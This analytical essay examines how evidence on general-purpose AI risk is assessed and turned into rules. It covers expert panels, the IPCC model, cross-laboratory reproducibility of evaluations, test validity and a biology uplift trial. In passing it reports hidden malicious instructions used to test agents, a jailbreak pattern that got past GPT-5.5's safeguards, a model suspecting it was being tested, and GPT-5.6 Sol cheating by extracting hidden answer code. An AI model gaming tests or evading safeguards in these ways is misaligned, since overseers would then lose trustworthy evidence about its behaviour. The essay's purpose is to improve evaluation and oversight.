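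A Delphi panel could also propose a threshold, such as the uplift in biology that should trigger safeguards. But the median can mislead. If half the panel wants a limit near 5 points and the other half near 25, the median might be 15, which hardly anyone supports. It would help to ask the experts separately how much additional harm they expect at each level of uplift and how much harm they consider acceptable. Evidence can help answer only the first question. Saeri and colleagues found a similar split in their results. They describe disagreement about who is exposed to a risk as mostly factual, and disagreement about who should be responsible for it as mostly about values.

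Their survey didn't ask which risks would be easiest to reduce. This would be a serious gap when choosing research questions, because a slightly less severe risk may deserve the money if a study could answer a question about it within a year.

### Three bodies that assess the evidence

Three bodies now assess the evidence on general-purpose AI for governments. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets those for the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. The International AI Safety Report has no comparable legal basis. It grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

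| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A chair leads independent writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members; the General Assembly appoints them | The Commission appoints up to 60 members after an open call |
| Mandate | Summarise research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to manage them | Summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | Advise on enforcing the AI Act and warn of systemic risks |
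| Review | Advisory panel and outside reviewers comment; writers decide | Governments can give their views up to twice a year | A rapporteur and two contributors may prepare a task; alerts need a majority of the panel |
| Dissent | The text describes disagreements among researchers | The first report left out findings without broad consensus | The operating rules provide for majority votes and do not mention minority opinions |
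| Output | A regular report and shorter updates | An annual report and thematic briefs | Opinions, recommendations and formal alerts |

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues say that 29 national governments back the report, but this does not mean that each government agreed to every sentence. Governments comment through their nominees, while the writers have the final say and make no policy recommendations. The writers can therefore finish a report in about a year and include findings that some governments dislike, though those governments can ignore them.

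The UN panel covers a wider subject and has a more formal link to governments. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's terms of reference without a vote on 26 August 2025. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40, according to Inquirer Plus. The United States objected to "the nontransparent way" in which this happened and said that it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. The members began their three-year terms on 12 February 2026 and serve independently of governments and companies.

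The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months later, and plans a fuller one for 2027. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven areas it covers, from the science of AI to human rights and the economy. This scope is much broader than the safety of the most capable models, so there is less room for any one test or threshold. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel found more than 40 governance frameworks worldwide, but that hardly anyone checks whether they work.

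Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it fits poorly with the panel's conclusion that clear evidence about AI may arrive too late to act on. Early signs of danger are usually contested, so requiring consensus will tend to exclude them.

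The resolution asks for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is also difficult to achieve. The panel called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. It did not specify a standard, but calling for stronger evaluation goes further than describing independent evaluation as weak.

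The EU panel is different because it advises a regulator about particular models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 members for two-year terms on 1 June 2026. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU or other European Economic Area countries. Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they publish declarations of interest. These rules are stricter than those of the Singapore conferences, which invited developers' staff to contribute.

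The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk at EU level or meet the criteria for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. It allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and require measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A rapporteur with the support of a third of the members can also ask for information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse the request.

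The Commission has considerable influence over the panel. It appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and chooses who works on each task, and the AI Office helps to run the secretariat. Members can prepare alerts on their own initiative, but they receive fees only for tasks the AI Office requested. Opinions and recommendations are public unless publication would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests", and that last exception could be broad.

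These projects overlap, so agreement among them is not fully independent confirmation. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and served on the committees for both Singapore documents, which also drew on that report.

### What the IPCC's procedures buy and cost

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, is the usual model for bodies like these. Its volunteer scientists assess published work in a cycle that takes more than five years, and the IPCC does no research of its own.

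Governments and observer organisations nominate authors for IPCC reports, and a bureau of elected scientists selects among them for a balance of expertise, regions and gender. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees. This gives many countries a stake in the result, although a government can leave out scientists it dislikes and some countries have few specialists to nominate. Experts comment on a first draft, then governments and experts comment on a second. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments, and the IPCC later publishes both comments and replies. This open review takes a great deal of unpaid work. The 2021 report on physical science received more than 78,000 comments.

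IPCC authors also grade their findings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between studies as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to judge their confidence on a five-step scale, from very low to very high. When they can estimate a probability, they use a fixed vocabulary in which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

With a scale like this, the UN panel could report early signs of danger without presenting them as settled. A single trial with 100 novices would count as limited evidence that a model helps people with biology, and confidence could rise if other laboratories got similar results. But two groups of authors can grade the same evidence differently, and readers may misunderstand the terms they use. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people in 24 countries took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities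 closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

In the last and most distinctive step, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must agree on each sentence by consensus. The scientists are in the room and can reject wording that contradicts the underlying report. This process makes it hard for a government to claim later that it never accepted the findings. The main drawback is that the summary can omit material on which governments disagree. In 2014, they could not agree on figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, so these figures appeared only in the full report.

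Line-by-line approval would suit AI less well, partly because models can change several times within one IPCC cycle. *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, in The Standard, cites UN panel figures showing that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A consensus rule would give both countries a veto over sentences about their own companies, and one of them already rejects the panel's authority. Graded confidence and published review comments seem easier to adopt, because neither requires governments to agree.

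### Keeping assessment apart from rule-making

Governments, not the IPCC, decide how much warming is acceptable. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they set the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. They then invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and its 2018 report compared these with the effects of 2°C. An AI panel could likewise tell drafters what harm to expect if they required safeguards at 5, 15 or 25 points of uplift, and leave the choice to them.

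The main argument for this division is that it protects the evidence. If the same people assess a test and set the limit, a developer that wants a looser limit has a reason to attack their assessment, and the assessors have a reason to defend an old assessment because a rule depends on it. Separation also makes it clear who is responsible for the limit. A body that answers to voters can defend a decision to accept some risk on everyone's behalf, which 40 scientists have no mandate to make. Separation also lets countries that tolerate different levels of risk use the same assessment.

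The objection is that the two tasks cannot be fully separated. Many apparently scientific statements contain a judgement about acceptable harm, as a threshold does. A panel that summed up the earlier uplift trial as "no convincing evidence of uplift" would be treating a false alarm as worse than a missed danger. The Delphi study shows how easily such judgements can enter a summary of findings. Saeri and colleagues describe their 10% mark as a reference level for comparing risks and "not an objective threshold", but in their conclusion they call a 10% chance of catastrophe unacceptable under most frameworks for governing risk. That may well be right, but their survey did not ask the experts what level of risk was acceptable.

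Scientists can answer this objection by stating their assumptions and leaving others to set the limit. But if assessors never talk to the people drafting the rules, they may answer questions that no rule depends on. In 1983, the US National Research Council advised agencies to distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, but did not recommend putting the two tasks in separate organisations.

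The EU has a similar arrangement for individual models, in which the panel issues alerts and the Commission decides how to respond. But the panel's members must first judge whether a suspected risk is serious enough for an alert, and two members who interpret the test results the same way could still vote differently. If the panel reported its estimate of the risk separately from its reasons for issuing the alert, the Commission could accept the estimate and still disagree about what to do.

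## Testing measurement methods across laboratories

The Commission and its scientific panel judge a model's risk largely from test results, and the same test can give different results when different people run it. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that the AI Act lets at least three parties evaluate a model: its developer, the AI Office, and independent experts acting for the AI Office. Suppose a rule limits a model's score on some dangerous task to 50%, and the developer measures 45% while the AI Office measures 55%. The developer could fairly object to a fine that depended on who ran the test.

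Researchers do pre-standardisation work to measure and reduce such differences before a standard requires the test. They focus mainly on reproducibility, meaning how closely different laboratories agree when they measure the same thing with the same method. Paskov and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. They use a separate term, portability, for how easily another institution can run the test on its own equipment.

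### The precedent in materials science

Governments had a similar problem with advanced materials in the 1980s. *Versailles project on advanced materials and standards (VAMAS)* (Early and Rook, 1996) explains that traditional tests did not suit these materials. VAMAS grew out of the 1982 G7 summit at Versailles. It aims to promote trade by giving shared tests and standards a technical basis, according to NIST's *Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards*. NIST, the US government's standards agency, takes turns chairing the project with Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL).

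VAMAS does the research and leaves setting standards to other bodies. Its steering committee approves projects and appoints the chairs of working groups, each of which covers one area of materials. There had been 39 of these groups by 2019, according to BMTA's *Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards* (2019). Quinn's *VARMAS After Twelve* reports that the ceramics group started in 1987 and has contributed to many formal national and international test methods.

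The main tool of this research is the inter-laboratory comparison. The organisers first write a common protocol, which fixes the procedure and lists what each laboratory must record. They then give every laboratory the same sample, which for an AI test means the same version of the same model. Each laboratory runs the test several times without seeing anyone else's results. The organisers compare the scatter among each laboratory's runs with the scatter among the laboratories' averages. If the averages differ too much, the test isn't ready to be used in a rule, so the organisers look for the cause, revise the protocol and repeat the comparison, preferably with some laboratories that weren't in the first round.

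NPL led the first such comparison for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. StatNano (2022) reported that the comparison led to improvements, in some cases by a factor of 15, and that these would be the basis of a new international standard.

### How far two laboratories may differ

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, gives a simple formula for the total scatter:

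s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Here s_r is the standard deviation among repeated runs in one laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, and s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation. The reproducibility variance is the sum of the between-laboratory and within-laboratory variances.

In an invented test, a model attempts a set of biology problems, and its developer must add safeguards if it solves at least 50% of them. Repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the differences among laboratories add variation with a standard deviation of 8 points. A single result therefore has a standard deviation of √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5 points. The difference between two laboratories' results has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 12 points, and 95% of such differences fall within 1.96 times that. Two laboratories that test the same model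 may therefore differ by about 24 points by chance alone, with one reporting 38% and the other 62%.

This makes the 50% mark unusable for any model near it. If a model's average result across all laboratories would be 55%, a laboratory picked at random has a 28% chance of reporting less than 50%, assuming normally distributed results. Two laboratories would get results on opposite sides of 50% in 40% of cases. A developer that could commission five laboratories and submit only the lowest result would have about an 80% chance of avoiding the safeguards.

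More runs in the same laboratory barely reduce the combined deviation. Averaging 100 runs reduces the within-laboratory part from 3 points to 0.3, but the combined deviation only from 8.5 to 8. The laboratory would still report a very small margin of error, because that margin covers only the scatter among its own runs. A better protocol helps much more. If it reduced the between-laboratory deviation to 1 point and each laboratory averaged ten runs, two laboratories would usually agree to within 4 points.

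Drafters could instead keep the poor test and lower the limit. For 95% of laboratories to catch a model that averages 50%, the limit would have to be about 36%. But a model that averages 40% would then trigger the safeguards in roughly two out of three laboratories, so this choice again decides who bears the uncertainty. Drafters could also name a single official laboratory. That would prevent contradictory verdicts, but nobody would find out if the laboratory scored every model 8 points too low.

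### Three institutes test one model

AI safety institutes have started to run comparisons of this kind. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot that the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran just before the network's founding meeting. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on school maths problems and on a reading-comprehension test in which some questions have no answer. They documented their settings and met every week. Only the American institute ran another test, in 14 languages, so that test could not measure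 agreement between laboratories.

| Institute | Maths, first result (%) | Maths, after debugging (%) | Reading (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | unchanged | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | unchanged | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The maths results differed by up to 6.5 points, even though the American and Singaporean teams had given the model the same worked examples. The three teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long the model could reason before it was cut off. Correcting these differences reduced the standard deviation across the three scores from 3.4 points to 0.9. These figures are rough because only three laboratories took part, but they show how much of the variation came from the code around the model.

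The British and American ranges still don't overlap, so each institute's stated margin was probably too small to cover differences between institutes. The test was also easy for this model, so the laboratories' scores were all close to 100% and had little room to differ. A harder test might have spread them further apart.

The teams deliberately wrote different instructions for the reading test. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's. Neither result is wrong, because the teams put different amounts of effort into eliciting the model's abilities. OpenAI makes a similar point about the software that runs a model during a test. If that software saves progress and retries failed actions, the model may finish a task it never completes in a simpler set-up. A rule that specifies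 a test and a limit but not the set-up would leave the developer a lot of freedom to influence the result.

### Adding languages and agents

Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The tests were conversational, and a language model judged the answers.

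In 2025, a third exercise moved on to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. One tested whether two unnamed models would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were innocent but easy to handle unsafely. An agent passed if it behaved safely, which could mean refusing, ignoring the hidden instruction or asking for clarification.

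The larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. The best pass rates in the second exercise were about 99%. Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises used different models and tasks, so the lower pass rates only suggest that agents are harder to keep safe.

Singapore ran the main tests, while the other institutes translated the tasks and judged the agents' behaviour in their own languages. The results therefore can't show whether nine laboratories would get the same score. A gap between the French and Korean scores might come from the model, the translation or stricter judges.

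The results show that scoring can cause large variation in pass rates. Two language models also judged the agents. One disagreed with the human judges on 15% to 36% of cases, and the other on 23% to 41%. If all the disagreements went in the same direction, changing the judge would change the pass rate by the same number of percentage points. In most disagreements, the model was more lenient, though in Mandarin both models were stricter than the humans. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymizing it. The report even gives two English pass rates for the larger of the tested models, 57% in its chapter on Farsi and 60% in its chapter on French.

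The other strand, on cybersecurity, came closer to a true comparison. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises from two public test sets. They agreed on a common baseline, with ten attempts per exercise, and then each varied different settings. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text the models could process brought almost no extra successes. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a protocol could halve the number of attempts.

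However, the statistical analysis estimated only the effects of the settings, with no term for the institute that ran the test. It could therefore show which settings a protocol should hold constant, but it could not estimate s_L, the variation between laboratories. The report is also inconsistent about temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are and was the only setting that clearly mattered. According to the results, higher temperatures worsened Model E's performance, but the summary attributes this effect to Model F. A protocol based on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

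Some exercises were faulty. The instructions for one named a file "encrypt.txt" when the actual file was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Every laboratory that used the same exercise would get the same low score. Laboratories can therefore agree closely and still share an error, so researchers need separate evidence that a test measures the right thing.

### Turning the exercises into written methods

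The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, do much of this work on methods. The British institute develops Inspect, free software for running tests, and wrote the statistical software for the third exercise. CAISI supplied the version used for one of the hacking test sets. The pilot teams found their errors by reading test logs, and the two organizations have published joint advice on how to do this.

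In June 2025, the US Secretary of Commerce told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network has since based its own guidance on CAISI's draft on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI states that it will advocate for US interests in the network, so the choice of methods is not purely scientific.

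NIST has another way to get research into standards early. In 2025, it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", which are preliminary texts that it writes with public input before a standards committee starts work. Its first topics included how to test AI systems and how to document models and datasets. NIST then offers the text to a formal standards organisation, whose members can change or reject it. Zero drafts start with a public body, whereas the Appia Foundation's specifications start with companies. But most of the people who comment on an early draft may still be paid by companies to do so.

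By February 2026, the network had agreed on eight points, including that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the members could not agree on how flexible report templates should be. A strict template makes results easier to compare but may fit some tests badly.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first shared protocol, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which incorporates several lessons from the pilot. Under the protocol, evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to measure the most it can do. They should also record the model version, the company that hosts it, the exact version of the test code and all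 settings.

The guidance also recommends using 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust the prompts and keeping the rest for the final score. Otherwise, evaluators may tune their prompts to the questions they report on. But with this split, a test with 100 questions would leave only 20 to 30 for the final score. With 25 questions and a score near 50%, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. The guidance describes these shares as only a rule of thumb, since a large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

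A footnote points out that the EU Code's safety chapter already requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. Yet the guidance covers only automatically scored tests, most of which measure capabilities. It leaves out agents, uplift studies and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which are closer to the dangers the Code addresses. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the focus of the next round. Britain and Canada have separately agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and work on interoperable standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*.

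### Where AI models differ from graphene

VAMAS can send the same material to every laboratory, but institutes can't always be sure they are testing the same model. Some hosting companies may run it at lower numerical precision or let it read less text at once, and either can change what it can do. Even at temperature zero, when a model should always choose its most likely answer, results vary a little, partly because of how the host groups requests.

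The guidance therefore suggests comparing early results with published scores, including the developer's, and investigating large discrepancies. This catches faults like Singapore's in the pilot. But if a laboratory looks for errors only when its results differ from the developer's, its final results will tend to match the developer's. Also examining a sample of the results that agree would be safer.

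Open models avoid part of the problem because each institute can download and keep an identical copy. This probably helps explain why the institutes used them in the pilot and the hacking tests. Many of the models that raise the most concern are closed, and their developers decide who gets access. For a comparison, several laboratories need the same version at the same time, with its safeguards on for all of them or off for all of them. Each extra laboratory also makes the model somewhat easier to steal, so developers have a legitimate reason to limit the number. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, note that the original British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. The AI Office has them, but its partners abroad may still need the developer's consent.

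A second round of testing with a revised protocol could also easily take so long that the developer releases a newer model before it ends. The AI Office announced its part in the third exercise in July 2025, and the full report came out the following January. The revised protocol may still be useful for the newer model, since a fault in extracting answers can affect any model, but other findings may not apply. For example, Seah and colleagues expect that more capable models might benefit from the extra text that barely helped the two models they tested.

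Secrecy is also an obstacle, because a test for dangerous biology may contain instructions for making a weapon. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as other institutes, and to the developer. Evaluators would describe how they built a dangerous dataset without releasing it. They would also withhold a large part of harmless test sets, because developers may otherwise train models on the answers, deliberately or not.

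Developers have drawn up a similar scheme for their own biological tests. Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), a company shares information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so will cause no harm. This is sensible for recipes and attack methods, but it also gives the company a respectable reason to withhold an embarrassing result. Someone outside the company should therefore check how it sorts the information.

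Institutes can still publish how many laboratories ran a secret test and how far their results differed. Drafters could use those figures to decide whether a limit is workable, and the figures wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Outsiders would still have to trust the laboratories to find faulty questions in a secret test, whereas anyone can look up the hacking exercise and see that it names the wrong file.

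## What evidence a requirement should rest on

Laboratories can agree on a test score without knowing how it relates to danger, and a safety requirement depends on more than its test. Suppose drafters set the limit in the earlier uplift clause at 5 percentage points and name the safeguard, a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. They are then making four claims, any of which can be false while the others are true: the hazard is real, the test measures it, the threshold is in the right place, and the safeguard works.

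### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What usually stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is real | Expert argument, incident records, controlled trials | Whether a harm that has never happened could happen |
| The test measures the hazard | Comparison of test scores with results in realistic settings | Whether the link holds for newer models |
| The threshold is in the right place | Estimates of the harm to expect at each level | How much harm to accept |
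| The safeguard works | Attacks by skilled testers, incident records after release | Whether somebody will find a better attack |

Most of the evidence about the worst hazards is expert argument. Specialists set out the steps an attacker would have to take and judge where a model would help. Nothing better exists for a catastrophe that has never happened, but an argument may seem plausible even if it includes a step that hardly anyone could carry out.

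Incident records are more useful where harm is frequent. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must tell the AI Office within two days if a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Over a few years, such reports could show how often models contribute to attacks.

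A record without accidents is weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it broke apart during its tenth launch in 1986. Even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

Setting the threshold requires an estimate of how many people would attempt the task, which no laboratory test measures. A rise of 6 percentage points in the success rate means 60 more successes for every 1,000 people who try, so the resulting harm depends on how many people try. Intelligence agencies or criminologists might have an estimate.

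To find out whether a safeguard works, testers have to attack it as hard as a real adversary would. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They used OpenAI's coding tool to build software that applied the pattern automatically. A test with simpler prompts would have supported only the claim that the safeguards stop less determined attackers.

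### Validity and elicitation

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept its designers want to measure. A virology quiz may be a valid test of knowledge but a poor test of whether a model can help a novice complete an experiment. A test has external validity if its results also hold in the real world. An experiment has internal validity if the factor under study, rather than some other difference between the groups, caused the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) notes that the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate both internal and external validity.

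Many tests may not meet that requirement. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same articles agreed only moderately on how to classify them. The review covered academic benchmarks up to 2024, so it doesn't show how good developers' private tests are.

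Some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A safety test could have the same flaw if its designers picked the questions that software can mark most easily. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic scoring creates pressure to choose such questions.

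Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, matters most when the score is low. A test that gives the model an hour and no tools is poor evidence of what an attacker with a month and a budget could do with it. The UK AI Security Institute raised the amount of text a model could process in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of words). OpenAI reports that performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest setting. The result was therefore a lower bound on what the model could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's rule that signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model.

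Models can also recognise a test. The evaluator Apollo created a situation in which GPT-5.5 understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, while none did in the comparison condition. If a model behaves well partly because it thinks it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

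### What a test report must disclose

Outsiders can check a test only if they know what the testers did. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. It has 28 criteria, although some are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automatic ones. OpenAI has published a list of its own that covers agents and safeguards too. Taken together, the two lists would have a usable report disclose:

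- the danger the test is about, and which results would indicate or rule out a capability of concern;
- the number and type of questions, with an example and the model's response;
- the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test;
- the prompts, tools and surrounding software, and the time, tokens and attempts the model had;
- who or what graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed;
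- typical and best results, the number of runs and the margin of error;
- how people performed on the same test, or why a human comparison was not possible;
- any cheating, refusals, memorised answers, faulty questions or deliberate underperformance, and how these affected the score;
- what would have changed the conclusion, and whether the testers registered this in advance;
- any notable disagreement about the results, and how long staff had to interpret them before release.

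Both lists concern reporting, and a developer can thoroughly describe a bad test, but the description would let readers notice the problem. For example, a statement that a model "scored below experts" means little unless readers know who the experts were and how hard they tried.

Some details would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give such details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details with such bodies. Signatories of the Code must also give the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market, so the regulator may know more than the public.

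OpenAI, which has a stake in how others test its models, asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own agent software. This probably makes them less likely to underestimate the model. But OpenAI then supplies part of the test setup, so evaluators should compare the results with those from other software.

### A trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial can show whether benchmark scores translate into help for real people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups.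 The 76 in one group could use the internet, and the 77 in the other could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference and its 95% confidence interval are:

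difference = 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 points

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

interval = −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6 points

This formula is rough when so few people succeed. Newcombe's method, which copes better with small counts, gives about −10 to +7 points.

The trial therefore doesn't show that the models were useless. Its data are consistent with a true increase of 6 percentage points, which would have nearly doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. A 90% chance would require roughly 540 people per group, seven times as many as each group had.

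The trial does rule out some effects, but which ones depends on whether a rule expresses uplift as a difference or a ratio. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The predicted increase of 15 points is well outside the trial's interval for the difference, but the predicted ratio of 2.25 is inside its 95% interval for the ratio, which runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A large ratio is still possible because the true success rate without AI may be lower than 6.6%, and multiplying a small number by 2.5 adds only a few points. If drafters write "substantial uplift" without specifying the measure, developers can choose either one.

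The choice of task matters just as much. In cell culture, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a gap of 13.5 points. Judged by the best estimate alone, a model would exceed a 5-point limit if the limit applied to cell culture, but not if it applied to the whole sequence.

That gap narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, although Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI did improve cell culture. Other results give this some support. The AI group finished the task about six days sooner, and the gap was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Across all tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a model that pools the tasks, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But Hong and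 colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is more useful for designing the next trial than for setting a rule.

The trial's clearest lesson is that high benchmark scores alone are weak evidence of novice uplift. Models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, yet novices with access to them did not complete the sequence more often than novices without access. Many participants may have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. It didn't test safeguards, because the classifiers were off, or any models newer than mid-2025.

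The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety body, partly funded the trial. Its representative was on the advisory board that authorised publication, though funders had no authority over the design.

### Fixing the scoring rule in advance

After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success in one task to a fifth of the original figure. A change this late would normally be suspect, but they made it before learning who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either result.

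Testers of a single model have no such protection, because they know whose score they are changing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

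| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | none given |

Suppose a rule requires stricter security for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is below that limit under METR's standard method and far above it under the other two. If they could choose the method after seeing the table, a developer would choose the first and a campaigner the last, and either could give a respectable reason.

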